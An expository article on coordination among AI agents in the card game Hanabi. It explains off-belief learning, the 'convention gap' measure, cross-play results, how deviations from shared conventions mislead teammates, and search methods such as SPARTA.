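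In Hanabi the cancellation is not quite exact, because a hint must point to at least one card. If your hand contains two colours and two ranks, a teammate has at most 14 legal moves (four hints, five plays and five discards), but if it contains five of each, the teammate has up to 20. Any particular hint from a random player is therefore slight evidence that your hand has little variety. The effect was small in simulations by Fukushima and colleagues, where players who received random legal hints failed only 0.10 to 0.53 percentage points less often than the hints' literal content predicted.

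### Why there is only one answer

In self-play, the value of a hint depends on how the partner will interpret it, and the right interpretation depends on when players give the hint. This circular problem can have several equally good solutions, and which one a training run finds depends on chance. Off-belief learning removes the circularity by fixing the interpretation in advance.

The proof by Hu and colleagues works backwards from the end of the game. At the last move, the reference policy fixes the agent's beliefs and nothing comes afterwards, so each action has one value. The formula turns those values into one set of probabilities, giving equally good actions equal probability rather than choosing between them arbitrarily. The same argument then applies to the move before it, and so on back to the start. Two people who separately run the calculation with the same reference policy and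 temperature will therefore get the same policy.

The proof assumes that only one player moves at a time. In the lever game, where two strangers pull levers simultaneously, off-belief learning is the same as self-play and could settle on any lever. A designer can avoid this by making the players move in order and hiding the first player's choice from the second. But the second player then assumes that the first pulled a lever at random, so every lever looks equally good and both players end up choosing at random. Off-belief learning can therefore make separately trained agents agree on a poor policy, since their expected score here is still only 0.1 points.

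### Bringing inference back one level at a time

Agents that learn from a random reference policy are called level 1. The designer trains level 2 by repeating the step with the level-1 policy as the reference, then trains level 3 with the level-2 policy as the reference, and so on.

A level-2 agent can learn from its teammate's choices because level-1 agents do not choose at random. If level-1 agents hinted with the probabilities in the previous section's invented example, a hint would leave a level-1 agent's belief that the card is playable at 0.3 but raise a level-2 agent's to 0.87. A level-2 agent can also learn from what its teammate avoids. If the teammate passes up a move that looks good, it has probably seen something that makes the move bad.

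Hu and colleagues traced some of the higher levels' conventions back to level 1. A level-1 agent that wants a card played sometimes names its colour first and sometimes its rank, depending on which is more likely to let the partner identify a playable card from grounded information. Level-2 agents start to use this order as a signal, and later levels strengthen and refine it. These conventions have the same origin in every training run, unlike a rule such as "blue means play the leftmost card".

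If the calculation is exact, each new level scores at least as well in self-play as the one before, except for a possible small loss due to the temperature. If repeating the step eventually stops changing the policy, no player can gain more than a similarly small amount by deviating alone.

### The cat-and-dog game

Hu and colleagues first tested the method on a small game. Alice sees a pet, which is equally likely to be a cat or a dog, and Bob has to identify it. Alice can leave a light on or off as a signal, which doesn't affect the score. She can remove a barrier so that Bob sees the pet himself, which takes 5 points off the score, or end the game and gain 1 point. If she does not end it, Bob can guess, which gains 10 points if he is right and loses 10 if he is wrong, or give up and gain half a point.

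Two codes earn the highest possible score of 10. Either "on" means cat and "off" means dog, or the reverse. In ten self-play training runs, some pairs learned one code and some the other. When the researchers paired Alices with Bobs from different runs, about half the combinations scored +10 and the rest −10.

At level 1 of off-belief learning, Bob treats the light as random. The values of Alice's options follow from that:

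| Alice's action | Bob's best reply | Team's total |
|---|---|---|
| Light on or off | give up, since a guess is worth 0 on average | 0.5 |
| End the game | none | 1 |
| Remove the barrier | name the pet he sees | 10 − 5 = 5 |

Alice therefore removes the barrier, and the team scores +5 whether or not the two agents trained together. If they share a code for the light, using it scores +10, which is 5 points more than removing the barrier, but if their codes are opposite, it scores −10, which is 15 points less. If Alice thinks Bob shares her code with probability p and otherwise has the opposite one, the expected score from using the light is 10p − 10(1 − p), which is higher than 5 only if p is above 0.75.

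Off-belief learning treats the past and the future differently, and this difference matters. An older approach, *cognitive hierarchies*, also begins with a random policy, but each level expects its partner to keep acting like the level below. A level-1 Alice would expect Bob to choose at random even after seeing the pet. His three options average about 0.17 points, so she would expect to lose 4.83 points by removing the barrier and would end the game for 1 point instead. At higher levels, these agents adopted an arbitrary code for the light and never learned to remove the barrier.

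The game also exposed a weakness of off-belief learning. At higher levels, separate training runs started to produce different policies, although in theory they should have produced the same one. Some situations rarely came up in training, so the agents' estimates for them were noisy, and each further level amplified the noise. Hu and colleagues suggest that a higher temperature could reduce the problem.

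### Scores in Hanabi

Hanabi is too large for the exact calculation, so Hu and colleagues first trained a neural network to predict a player's hidden hand from what that player had seen, using games played by the reference policy. They then trained the agents in ordinary games, but judged each move in an imagined game. The program drew a hand from the network's predictions, made the move, and let the partner reply with the current policy. The agent learned from the points scored in the imagined game rather than the real one, so the partner's actual reasons for its earlier hints could not affect what the agent learned.

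The researchers trained five separate sets of agents for each level and tested them in two-player games, scoring a game as zero if the team lost all its lives. The last column gives the scores with Clone Bot, a program trained to imitate the players in about 240,000 human games.

| Agents | Self-play | Cross-play | With Clone Bot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
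| Level 3 | 23.93 | 23.68 | 16.54 |
| Level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

A team can thus get about 21 of the 25 points with almost no inference from its members' choices. In more than 60% of level 1's plays, the player knew the card's colour and rank. In another 28%, the player knew only the rank, and in the games the researchers inspected, those cards were safe whatever their colour. Level 1 used up hints quickly, so late in the game it sometimes played a card or two blind, but it stopped doing so when the team had only one life left.

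From level 1 to level 4, the average score rises by 3.18 points in self-play and 2.91 in cross-play. With three players, the self-play score rises from 20.52 to 23.38. These gains are large given the maximum score of 25. In self-play, the average shortfall from a perfect score drops from 4.08 points at level 1 to 0.90 at level 4.

The three points measure what this learning method gained by interpreting teammates' choices, not what the best possible conventions would add. The higher levels build on level 1's habits, so the method can't reach an arbitrary scheme like a hat code. Level 1 also only approximates the best grounded policy, and a better approximation would narrow the difference. Level 1's score doesn't show how a team of strangers would do, because its members all follow one policy and rely on each other to use literal information well. With Clone Bot, they averaged only 13.56.

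The quarter-point gap between the Bayesian Action Decoder and a similar agent without explicit inferences measures something different again, because the latter trained by self-play and could develop conventions, whereas off-belief learning prevents level 1 from doing so.

Later training has raised the scores. Forkel, Ruhdorfer and colleagues (*High Entropy Regularization Leads to Symmetry-Equivariant Policies in Dec-POMDPs*, 2025) reimplemented off-belief learning and reached 24.35 in self-play and 24.30 in cross-play at level 6. They also trained agents by ordinary self-play, with a stronger reward for keeping their choices random during training, and these agents scored 24.45 in cross-play. Agents therefore don't need off-belief learning to be compatible with each other in Hanabi, though it remains the method that separates grounded play from inference.

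Cross-play scores like these come from several runs of the same program, but two independent teams would each write their own. In *Is Inter-Seed Cross-Play Enough?*, Wolski, Hoernle and colleagues (2026) tested whether this matters by varying the code of Other-Play, another method for zero-shot coordination, in the cooperative card game Yokai. They found that mixing implementations made no meaningful difference, but left open whether the same is true of off-belief learning.

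Agents with a high cross-play score can also do badly with partners who learned their conventions elsewhere. Chirra, Nakahashi and colleagues retested the released level-4 agents in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (November 2026), and the agents scored 24.12 in self-play and 23.76 in cross-play. The same agents averaged 5.19 with a bot that follows conventions taught to human players, although that bot scores 21.05 with a copy of itself. They also report that level-4 agents in a nine-card version of Yokai averaged 4.5 in self-play but only 2.8 in cross-play, so the theoretical guarantee of a unique policy did not hold up well there.

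### The convention gap

Scores show how much a team gains overall, but not which plays the gain comes from. Fukushima and colleagues therefore compare how often plays fail with how often they should have failed on grounded information. They call the difference the *convention gap*:

convention gap = average predicted failure rate − actual failure rate

The predictions come from an imaginary observer who takes hints literally and calculates each card's chance of failing, as the first section did to get 5/8 for the red-or-blue card. When hints also give information about other cards, the observer has to weigh every hand the player could be holding, because if another card must be the last red 2, this one can't be.

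Suppose five plays have predicted failure rates of 40%, 40%, 40%, 20% and 60%, and one of them fails. The average prediction is 40% and the actual rate is 20%, so the gap is +20 percentage points.

In October 2026, Fukushima and Puphal used this measure to compare people with agents trained by off-belief learning. The agents played 1,000 self-play games at each level, including a level 5 that Hu and colleagues had released but not reported on. The human data come from 425 two-player games on hanab.live.

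| Players | Predicted failures | Actual failures | Convention gap (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Level 1 | 7.8% | 6.3% | +1.57 |
| Level 2 | 15.4% | 3.0% | +12.40 |
| Level 3 | 19.1% | 2.2% | +16.91 |
| Level 4 | 22.3% | 2.5% | +19.88 |
| Level 5 | 24.1% | 2.4% | +21.68 |
| People | 31.4% | 5.3% | +26.16 |

The higher levels choose plays that look much riskier to the literal observer, yet they fail less often than level 1. Level 1's small positive gap could come from a teammate's habit of hinting useful cards, so it doesn't show that level 1 has conventions.

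Three quarters of level 5's total gap comes from plays made immediately after a colour hint pointed to the card, a pattern very close to "green means play". These plays grew from 18.1% of all plays at level 1 to 40.4% at level 5. The information does not lose its value if the player waits. When level 5 did something else first and then played a card it knew only by colour, the gap was as high as +62.2 points. Over the game, the gap started small, peaked around turns 20 to 24 and then fell.

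### What people do that the agents don't

People and level 5 had almost the same gap when they played a card straight after a colour hint to it. They differed most when a hint pointed to one card and the player then played another, as in the finesse. For these plays, the gap after a colour hint was +61.3 points for people and +13.7 for level 5, and after a rank hint it was +41.1 and +10.3. People also made such plays far more often. Those that came straight after a colour hint made up 2.64% of people's plays, compared with 0.28% of level 5's.

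Fukushima and Puphal suggest that off-belief learning may be unable to represent this convention. Each level interprets a hint as if the level below had given it. If level 1 hints a card only to tell its partner about that card, level 2 has no basis for connecting the hint with a different card, so later levels have nothing to build on.

The advantage is large per play, but the plays are rare, so they contribute only about 2 of the 26 points in the human total (their frequency multiplied by their gap). Plays of cards hinted on an earlier turn matter more to the overall difference, contributing about 7 points for people and 2 for level 5. Level 5 makes up part of this difference by playing more often straight after a colour hint.

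A second collection of 1,858 games from the same site showed a similar human gap, +27.62 points, and the same pattern across situations. It excluded teams that lost all their lives, which raises the figure. In the first collection, even pairs who appeared together only once, and whose members appeared in at most two games, had a gap of +22.1 points, probably because they had already learned the conventions the site's community teaches.

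### Blocking the conventions

A large gap in some situation does not prove that the team needs the convention used there. To test this, Fukushima and Puphal blocked the eight kinds of play that contributed most to level 5's gap. Whenever an agent's first choice was a blocked kind of play, it had to take its next-best action instead. Every version played the same 1,000 decks. Since any interference can hurt a team, they also blocked plays at random, regardless of kind, to measure how much harm that did.

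Blocking the most important kind of play lowered the average score by 0.39 points, but random blocking at the same rate lowered it by 0.27. The difference of 0.12 was too small to distinguish reliably from zero. When each of the eight kinds was blocked separately, the effects added up to a drop of 0.77 points, whereas blocking all eight together lowered the score by 1.84. Extrapolating from lower rates, the researchers estimated that random blocking would account for about one point of that 1.84-point drop.

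The agents seem to have conveyed the same information in other ways when only one way was closed. This was easiest to see when the researchers stopped both players from playing a card immediately after a colour hint to it. The score fell from 24.10 to 22.07, but many of the blocked plays happened a turn later. The share of plays using cards hinted earlier rose from 34% to 66%, and their gap nearly tripled.

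When the researchers forbade the level-5 agents to play any card that hints had identified only by colour, the score fell by 5.77 points, to about 18.3. That is lower than the level-1 score, which is reached with hardly any inference. The level-5 agents could not retrain, so they went on giving hints that their partners could no longer act on. Taking a convention away from a team that relies on it can therefore lower the score by much more than the convention originally raised it. For this reason, Fukushima and Puphal treat the losses they measured as upper limits on what a retrained team would lose.

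### What the gap does not measure

A larger gap doesn't mean better play. The people had a larger gap than Level 5 but averaged fewer points, 18.52 compared with 24.16. A player who plays only cards that are certain to fit has a gap of exactly zero, no matter how much the partner's hints convey. Positive and negative gaps in different situations can also cancel out.

A positive gap doesn't necessarily prove a convention either. In simulations, Fukushima and colleagues got a gap of up to +15.5 points by pairing a partner that hinted playable cards with a simple program that played whatever card it was hinted. The steady rise from level to level makes learned inference a more convincing explanation for the higher levels of off-belief learning, but the gap alone can't prove it.

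The gap also depends on both players. Fukushima and colleagues analysed 2,040 games in which people played with one of three hand-written programs. The predicted failure rate for the cards people chose to play was similar with each program, at 38% to 41%. Their actual failure rate was 14.4% with a program that chose hints by reasoning about what the human should do and interpreted the human's hints in the same way, compared with 34.4% with one that simply gave new information.

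Pairing agents trained at different levels of off-belief learning had a similar effect. In the games that Fukushima and Puphal analysed, level 1 and level 5 averaged 19.33 points together, less than the 21.09 that level 1 scored with a copy of itself. When a level-5 agent played a card immediately after receiving a colour hint, the play failed 0.8% of the time with another level-5 agent and 13.3% of the time with a level-1 agent. Level 5 had learned to treat a colour hint as a sign that the card was playable, but level 1 often gave the hint only to identify the colour.

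## How does departing from the convention mislead teammates?

A *deviation* is an action that the agreed joint policy does not prescribe in that situation. The action itself may be harmless, or even better than the agreed one. But teammates interpret it as if it followed the agreed policy, so they can become confident in a false belief and act on it.

### What one misleading hint costs

In the invented example of the playable card, a hint raised your belief that the card was playable from 0.3 to 0.87. Suppose a successful play gains 1 point, a failed play loses 2, and keeping the card scores 0. If the card is playable with probability p, playing it scores p − 2(1 − p) = 3p − 2 points on average, so playing is better than keeping the card only if p is above two thirds.

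After the hint, you expect playing the card to gain about 0.62 points, so you play it. But if your teammate ignored the convention and would have been just as likely to hint an unplayable card, p is still 0.3 and the expected value of the play is −1.1 points. Without the hint you would have kept the card, so the hint leaves the team 1.1 points worse off on average and uses up an information token.

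The −1.1 figure is an average over playable and unplayable cards. Your teammate can see the card, so they could have known whether your play would succeed. A stray hint does no immediate harm if it points to a playable card, but loses you the full 2 points if it points to an unplayable one.

The lack of a hint can mislead too. Under the convention, it lowers your belief that the card is playable to 0.08. If your teammate sees that the card is playable but uses the turn for something the convention doesn't allow for, you may throw the card away.

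### Three kinds of misreading

Some senders ignore how their teammates will read an action. Your teammate might name a card's colour because you will need it in ten turns, without considering that you will take the hint as a signal to play now. Level-1 agents trained by off-belief learning gave hints this way to their level-5 partners, whose plays then failed far more often than usual.

A sender who departs from the convention can correctly predict a teammate's next move but overlook the false beliefs that remain afterwards. Suppose you hold two playable cards, and your team's convention is to hint the older one first. Your teammate hints the newer one instead, because they hold the card that goes on top of it. You play it and the team scores. But you also conclude that the older card isn't playable, since your teammate would otherwise have hinted it, and a few turns later you discard it.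 If it was the last green 2, the team can no longer score the remaining four points in green.

Two agents can also mislead each other when each follows a different convention. Bard and colleagues found that one of their self-taught ACHA agents used colour hints to show that the partner's fourth card was probably safe to discard, while another used different colours to show which card the partner should play. If these two agents played together, one could play a card in response to a hint that meant it should discard.

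This last kind of misreading can be worse than a random hint. Suppose your teammate reverses your convention, hinting unplayable cards with probability 0.8 and playable ones with probability 0.05. A hinted card is then playable with probability 0.03, but you still believe the probability is 0.87. Playing it has an expected value of −1.92 points, nearly as bad as a certain failure.

The same mistake causes all three kinds. When the receiver updates its beliefs, it uses the agreed policy's value for π(a | s), the factor that describes how the teammate chooses, but something other than that policy produced the action. The rest of the calculation can be correct. In the example with two playable cards, the wrong value is the one for *not* hinting the older card.

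### How the errors build up

The mistake is easiest to measure in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. Before the hint, the odds that the card is playable are 3 to 7. Under the convention, a hint is 16 times as likely for a playable card as for an unplayable one (0.80 ÷ 0.05), so you multiply the odds by 16. If your teammate actually hints regardless of the card, the odds should stay at 3 to 7, and your estimate of them is 16 times too high.

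Each further misreading multiplies the error again. If your teammate gives a second hint of the same kind about the same card and you treat it as new evidence, your odds become 256 times too high, and you are 99% sure of something that has a 30% chance of being true.

The errors also spread between players, because players act on their beliefs and their teammates treat those actions as evidence. "Off-Belief Learning" (Hu et al.) gives the example of a convention built on top of another one. When a player doesn't play a card that a teammate has hinted as playable, this signals that something else is more urgent. Suppose your teammate gives you such a hint, but you follow a different convention and take it as advice to keep the card. You discard something else, so your teammate looks for an emergency that doesn't exist and may change their plans because of it.

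The game's rules correct some of these errors. A card that fails goes face up on the discard pile, so everybody learns what it was. But the team loses one of its three lives, and the correction applies only to that card. Unless the players also change their view of how their teammates choose hints, the next hint will mislead them in the same way.

### When both players search

Lerer and colleagues measured the damage in teams whose members shared a blueprint but tried to improve on it during play. Before each move, a searching player uses its private belief to sample hands it might be holding. For each legal move, it simulates the rest of the game with everybody following the blueprint, then picks the move with the best average score.

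If only one player searches, it is right to assume that its partner follows the blueprint. If both search independently, each player's beliefs become wrong once the other departs from the blueprint, because each uses the blueprint's probabilities to interpret moves chosen by search. Their simulations are also wrong, because each player simulates a partner who follows the blueprint on later moves, which the real partner will not do. Lerer and colleagues proved that a single searcher cannot lower the team's expected score, apart from a small sampling error, but this guarantee does not hold when several players search independently.

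In the extended version of the paper, Lerer and colleagues tested independent search in two-player Hanabi, with SmartBot as the blueprint. SmartBot averages 22.99 points with no search and 24.21 when one player searches. When both searched, a player was sometimes left with no possible states, so the researchers had each player allow for some uncertainty about its partner's strategy. They also varied how many points a player had to expect to gain before it departed from the blueprint.

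| Minimum gain (points) | Score with uncertainty 0.05 | Score with uncertainty 0.1 | Score with uncertainty 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.41 | 14.22 | 13.69 |
| 0.1 | 23.62 | 23.48 | 22.41 |
| 0.2 | 24.18 | 24.12 | 23.57 |
| 0.5 | 24.02 | 24.01 | 23.83 |

When players departed from the blueprint for any estimated gain, however small, the team scored about nine points less than if neither player had searched. Requiring an estimated gain of at least a tenth of a point recovered nearly all of that loss, so most of the harm came from departures that looked barely better than the blueprint. Many of these apparent gains may have been only sampling error, but each departure gave the partner false evidence. Lerer and colleagues describe this as corrupting the partner's beliefs, which is why they had players deviate only for a substantial gain.

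With a suitable threshold, two independent searchers beat the blueprint, so the harm from wrong beliefs does not always outweigh the benefit of better moves. But they did not beat a single searcher in any of the twelve settings. A second search helped only when the players coordinated their searches, which Lerer and colleagues also made possible.

Independent search can do well if something else keeps the players close to a shared policy. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Human-AI Coordination via Human-Regularized Search and Learning*, began with a network that imitated human Hanabi players. They then had both players search independently, with a penalty on moves to which the imitation network gave a low probability. Each player wrongly assumed that its partner was not searching, but their beliefs stayed approximately right because the penalty kept both close to the same human-like play.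 Networks trained on the resulting games averaged between 21.81 and 22.66 points in self-play, depending on the strength of the penalty, compared with 19.72 for the original imitation network.

### Beliefs that leave nothing possible

If an agent assumes that its teammate's policy is deterministic, a single unexpected action can break the belief update. Suppose everyone knows that one of your cards is a green 3, that the green stack has only reached 1, and that the team never hints the colour of an unplayable card. Your teammate now hints its colour. For every hand you might hold, the policy would have chosen a different action, so you multiply each hand's probability by zero. To normalise the results, you would then have to divide by their sum, which is also zero.

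When Bard and colleagues paired SmartBot with ACHA agents, SmartBot crashed in every game because the ACHA agents made moves that SmartBot's code assumed nobody would make. Simple repairs to the program stopped the crashes, but the teams then scored zero. An update that still produces an answer can therefore be as useless as one that crashes, and it is less obvious that something is wrong.

Hu and colleagues note in their work on human-regularised search that exact belief tracking may rule out every state when a partner departs even slightly from the blueprint. They instead estimated the beliefs with a neural network trained on games that included some exploratory moves. Such a network always produces an estimate, and they report that it often works well when people make moves the model did not predict.

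A belief network's answer may still be impossible, however. *Off-Team Learning*, by Cui, Hu and colleagues, studied the networks used in off-belief learning. The level-1 network normally learns from games between random players, which end quickly with almost no points, but is then used to interpret the much longer games that level-1 agents play.

Cui and colleagues deliberately made the problem worse by giving teams two lives instead of three and removing the check that rejects impossible hands. The network's guesses were then consistent with what the hints had publicly revealed on only about 83% of turns, and agents trained with it averaged 16.71 points in cross-play at level 1. When the researchers also trained the network on histories like those it would meet in use, more than 99.5% of its guesses were possible, and the agents averaged 21.15 points. Both networks were meant to assume the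 same random policy, so unfamiliar histories caused the difference, not a wrong convention. A partner who deviates can cause both problems, because their actions don't mean what the agent assumes and also lead to situations it never met in training.

### Partners from separate training runs

A mismatch in conventions can lower scores sharply. In their 2020 paper on Other-Play, Hu and colleagues tested agents trained by self-play with the Simplified Action Decoder, the successor to the Bayesian Action Decoder. The agents averaged 23.97 points with the partners they had trained with, but only 2.52 with partners from other runs of the same program. Leaving out the least compatible agent raised the latter average only to 3.02.

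These agents were competent, and each followed its own policy. Other-Play, which stops agents from building conventions on arbitrary differences such as which colour is which, produced almost the same self-play score, 23.93, but raised the cross-play score to 15.32. The agents could therefore play about as well with conventions that more partners would understand. Later methods have closed most of the remaining gap, and Cui and colleagues reached 24.30 in cross-play with an improved form of off-belief learning.

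Bard and colleagues had seen a similar collapse a year earlier. Their ten best two-player ACHA agents each scored 20 or more when paired with a copy of themselves, but scored far lower in mixed pairs, and some got almost nothing with any other partner. Four-player teams also did much worse when one member came from a different training run. Part of the drop comes from the published rule that a team scores zero if it loses a third life. They found that this rule matters much more in mixed teams than in self-play, where players are unlikely to misread each other.

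Separate training doesn't always produce incompatible conventions. Bard and colleagues also trained agents with a method called Rainbow, and these agents adopted nearly identical strategies in every run. They mostly used rank hints to show that the partner's newest card was playable. The researchers suspected that the agents' very short memory left them few conventions to choose from. In two-player self-play, these agents averaged 20.64 points, about two fewer than the best ACHA agent.

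Cui and colleagues counted how often each partner made the fatal mistake when a mixed team lost by running out of lives. When they paired agents trained by off-belief learning with Clone Bot, which imitates human players, the off-belief agents caused only 10.8% of these losses. With Rank Bot, another learned program, they caused 23.5%. Their partners caused the rest, as one would expect if the partners read too much into hints that the off-belief agents gave for their literal content. But Clone Bot also copies human mistakes, so it would have lost some games with any partner.

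The researchers then retrained the off-belief agents on situations from 3,200 of the partner's own games. The number of losses the agents caused fell by about a quarter with Rank Bot and by slightly more with Clone Bot. The training only made them better at judging their options in situations that such partners create. They still interpreted past actions as if a level-3 agent had chosen them, so they had not learned the partner's conventions. Some of the losses in mixed teams therefore come from inexperience with these situations, and an agent can reduce them without learning its partner's conventions.

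### Is an occasional slip really so harmful?

People misclick and learning programs experiment, but a teammate who errs on one turn in ten is still mostly following the agreed policy. These examples arguably treat every slip as though the teammate had abandoned the convention. A receiver can allow for slips by giving every action some probability in every state, so that no single unexpected action rules out every state.

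This does work when the receiver has a realistic idea of how often slips happen. Suppose that on some turns your teammate acts at random, hinting the card with probability 0.4 whether or not it is playable, and otherwise follows the convention from the example:

| Share of random turns | Belief after a hint | Expected points from playing |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.87 | +0.62 |
| 10% | 0.79 | +0.38 |
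| 20% | 0.72 | +0.16 |
| 30% | 0.65 | −0.04 |

If you know the share of turns on which your teammate acts at random, these beliefs are correct. Some hints will mislead you, but no more often than you expect, so the random actions are in effect part of the agreed policy. They still make hints less valuable, and once they exceed about 28% of turns, you do better to keep the card.

This caution lowers the scores of teams whose members underestimate each other's reliability. If you allow for 30% random turns but your teammate never slips, you keep the card after every hint and give up 0.62 points each time. In independent search, players needed some uncertainty about each other to keep their beliefs from becoming impossible. But for every minimum gain that Lerer and colleagues tried, the score also fell as they raised that uncertainty from 0.05, the smallest amount tested, to 0.2.

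Allowing for noise also gives little protection against a partner with a different convention. If you assume that 10% of turns are random, you will still treat a hint as about nine times as likely for a playable card as for an unplayable one. If your partner follows the reverse convention, the hint is 16 times as likely for an unplayable card. Assuming more noise makes you less confident in the wrong conclusion but never leads you to the right one. To avoid being misled, you would have to assume so much noise that you stopped acting on the hint's conventional meaning and relied only on its grounded information.

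### Detecting disagreement

Engineers who built teams of simulated pilots and soccer players in the 1990s faced a similar difficulty. Their agents agreed on plans, but a lost message or an unexpected event could leave some agents following one plan and the rest another.

*Towards Robust Teams with Many Agents* (Kaminka and Bowling, 2001) describes how an agent can notice this by watching its teammates. In one example, two attack helicopters have landed to wait while a scout looks for the enemy. When the scout finds the enemy, it radios the attackers and lands, and they should fly forward to join it. One attacker's radio fails, so that attacker keeps waiting. It can see that the scout has landed, which fits either the "join the scout" plan or an order to halt. It also sees the other attacker flying forward, which fits either "join the scout" or an ordinary flight.

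These possibilities combine in four ways. The waiting attacker scores each combination by dividing the number of agents by the number of different plans they would be following. If both teammates are joining the scout, three agents are following two plans, which gives 1.5. Every other combination has three agents following three plans, which gives 1. The attacker considers the combination with the most agreement, but even in that one its teammates are following a different plan from its own, so it detects that something has gone wrong.

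Giving teammates the benefit of the doubt in this way prevents false alarms, as long as the possibilities considered always include each agent's true plan. But it misses some real failures, because two agents can follow different plans while behaving, for the moment, just as they would if they shared one.

The number of combinations grows exponentially with the size of the team. Kaminka and Bowling's algorithm, YOYO, avoids listing them by representing only the cases in which all the agents agree. If none of those cases fits what the agents are doing, there is a disagreement. YOYO's running time grows only in proportion to the number of agents, and the researchers tested it on teams of thousands. SmartBot's impossible beliefs also indicate a disagreement, because if no hand could explain a teammate's hint under the shared rules, somebody isn't following them. A program could treat such a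 contradiction as a warning instead of crashing.

Many deviations are unlikely but possible under the convention, and these take longer to detect than impossible ones. In the playable-card example, a hinted card fails 13% of the time if your teammate follows the convention and 70% of the time if they ignore it. Suppose you initially think there is a 5% chance that they are ignoring it. If the first hinted card you play fails, that probability rises to 22%. It reaches 61% after a second failure and 90% after a third, but a Hanabi team loses its last life on the third failure.

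### Repairing it

Teams that can send messages don't have to wait for such evidence. *Towards Flexible Teamwork* (Tambe, 1997) lists failures in simulated helicopter teams that relied on coordination plans written in advance. One commander ended an attack and flew home alone, leaving the rest of the company at the battle position. In another exercise, a scout crashed into a hillside and the others waited indefinitely for its report. The programmers could add a rule for each failure, but new failures kept appearing.

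Tambe's program, STEAM, instead gives agents a general duty. If an agent privately learns that the team's current task is finished, impossible or no longer relevant, it must try to make sure that all its teammates know this, and know that the others know, rather than just stop.

Announcing everything would be slow, and in a battle it could be dangerous, so a STEAM agent weighs the cost. Let q be the probability that the others don't already share the information, M the penalty if the team falls out of step, and C the cost of a message. Staying silent costs qM on average, so the agent speaks if

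q × M > C

Pilots flying in good visibility don't report passing a waypoint, because their teammates have probably noticed and it matters little if they haven't. They do report enemy tanks on the route, even though the others may well have seen them too, because the consequences of missing them are serious.

The agent may also be unsure whether the event ends the task. If the probability that it does is r, and the penalty for a false alarm is N, the agent announces the end only if r × q × M > C + (1 − r) × N. When r is low and N is high, it can send a weaker message that reports only a threat to the task. Tambe had the agents use rough values such as low, medium and high instead of exact probabilities.

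STEAM also has routines for recovering from mistakes. An agent that starts a task because it wrongly thinks the team has agreed on it will stop when it learns otherwise from its teammates' messages, and join them in making the agreement properly. An agent that waits too long can tell from unexpected messages that the others have moved on, and looks ahead in the plan to catch up. If the team loses a member whose role is essential, the others look for a replacement whose existing duties are less critical, and the replacement announces the change to everyone. These repairs still depend on messages arriving. Kaminka and Bowling point out that real teams can only approximate full mutual belief, and that the assumptions they make to do so, such as perfect communication, sometimes fail.

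Hanabi players can correct a misleading hint only by giving another hint, which uses up a token and which a confused teammate may also misread. A correction is safer if it relies on the hint's literal content. Suppose you are about to play a green card after a misleading colour hint, the green stack is at 1, and a third player, who moves before you, can see that the card is a 4. If they hint its rank, you know that it is a green 4 and keep it, regardless of why anyone gave either hint.

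## When can an agent depart from the convention safely?

An agent can depart from the blueprint safely if it can predict what its teammates will do next, including any mistakes they make from misreading the departure. This is easiest when only one member departs and the rest follow a policy it knows. If several members depart, each also has to work out how the others are choosing. Lerer and colleagues developed a search method for each case and called the pair SPARTA, for Search for Partially Observing Teams of Agents.

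### One member searches

In single-agent search, the team agrees that one member, the searcher, may depart from the blueprint while everyone else follows it. On each of its turns, the searcher runs the simulations described in the previous section, in which the whole team, including the searcher, follows the blueprint after the action being tested. It takes the action with the highest average score if that score exceeds the score of the blueprint's choice by a set margin, which was 0.05 points in the Hanabi experiments.

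The teammates still interpret every action as if the blueprint had chosen it, so a departure can give them false beliefs. But the simulated teammates follow the same blueprint and misread the action in the same way, so the average scores already reflect the harm. In the previous section, a teammate hinted your newer playable card when the convention was to hint the older one first. If that teammate had been searching, then in many of the simulated games you would have discarded the older card, the last green 2, and the team would have lost four points. The teammate would have given the hint only if it still had the highest average score.

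The searcher's beliefs stay accurate because its teammates follow the blueprint. Since their policies are fixed, the searcher can treat them as part of the environment and solve a single-agent planning problem. It can always choose the blueprint's action, so with exact estimates it would never choose an action with a lower expected score than that one.

To extend this to a whole game, Lerer and colleagues add search one move at a time. They start with a team that follows the blueprint throughout, then let the searcher choose the first move, then the first two, and so on. Each step leaves the expected score the same or higher. This holds for the average over many deals, so a departure can still lower the score in a particular game.

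Safe departure also depends on the searcher knowing its teammates' policies exactly. Lerer and colleagues think this assumption is reasonable for teams of factory robots or self-driving cars from one company. They left open how well search performs when the searcher's model of its partner is wrong.

### How much a searcher can lose

Real estimates come from a limited number of simulations. If each estimate is within 0.1 points of the truth, the searcher might overrate a bad action by 0.1 and underrate the blueprint's action by 0.1, so it can lose at most 0.2 points on that move. These errors shrink with the square root of the number of simulations. Adding up the possible losses over a game gives the bound that Lerer and colleagues proved:

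V(search) − V(blueprint) ≥ −2TΔ|A| / √N

V is the expected score, T is the maximum number of moves in a game, Δ is the difference between the highest and lowest possible total reward, |A| is the number of actions, and N is the number of simulated games per move. Quadrupling N halves the possible loss.

The bound is very loose. A two-player Hanabi game lasts at most about 70 turns, with up to 20 possible actions per turn and a score between 0 and 25. With 10,000 simulations per move, the formula rules out only losses of more than 700 points, although a team can lose at most 25. Guaranteeing a loss of no more than one point would take nearly five billion simulations per move. The theorem shows that the risk disappears with enough computation, but only test games can show whether a practical amount is enough.

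### Everyone searches

When two members search independently, they misinterpret each other, which lowered the SmartBot team's score by about nine points in the worst case. Multi-agent search prevents this by having the members agree before the game on a blueprint, a search procedure and a random seed. When Ann searches, Ben runs the same search with the same random numbers, so he knows what she would have done in each situation. The team's actual policy therefore stays common knowledge, although it is no longer the blueprint.

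But Ben can't see his own hand, which in a two-player game is Ann's private information. So he has to repeat her search for every hand he might be holding and keep only the hands for which the search picks the action she took. Lerer and colleagues call this *range-search*. Ann has to run it too, even for hands she can see Ben doesn't have, because later searches depend on what she would have done in those cases and both players need the same answers.

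At the start of a game there are nearly ten million such hands, so range-search can require nearly ten million times as much computation as a single search. The team therefore agrees on a *maximum range*. If more hands than that are consistent with common knowledge, the player whose turn it is follows the blueprint instead of searching. Everyone can count these hands, so everyone knows whether the player is searching or following the blueprint.

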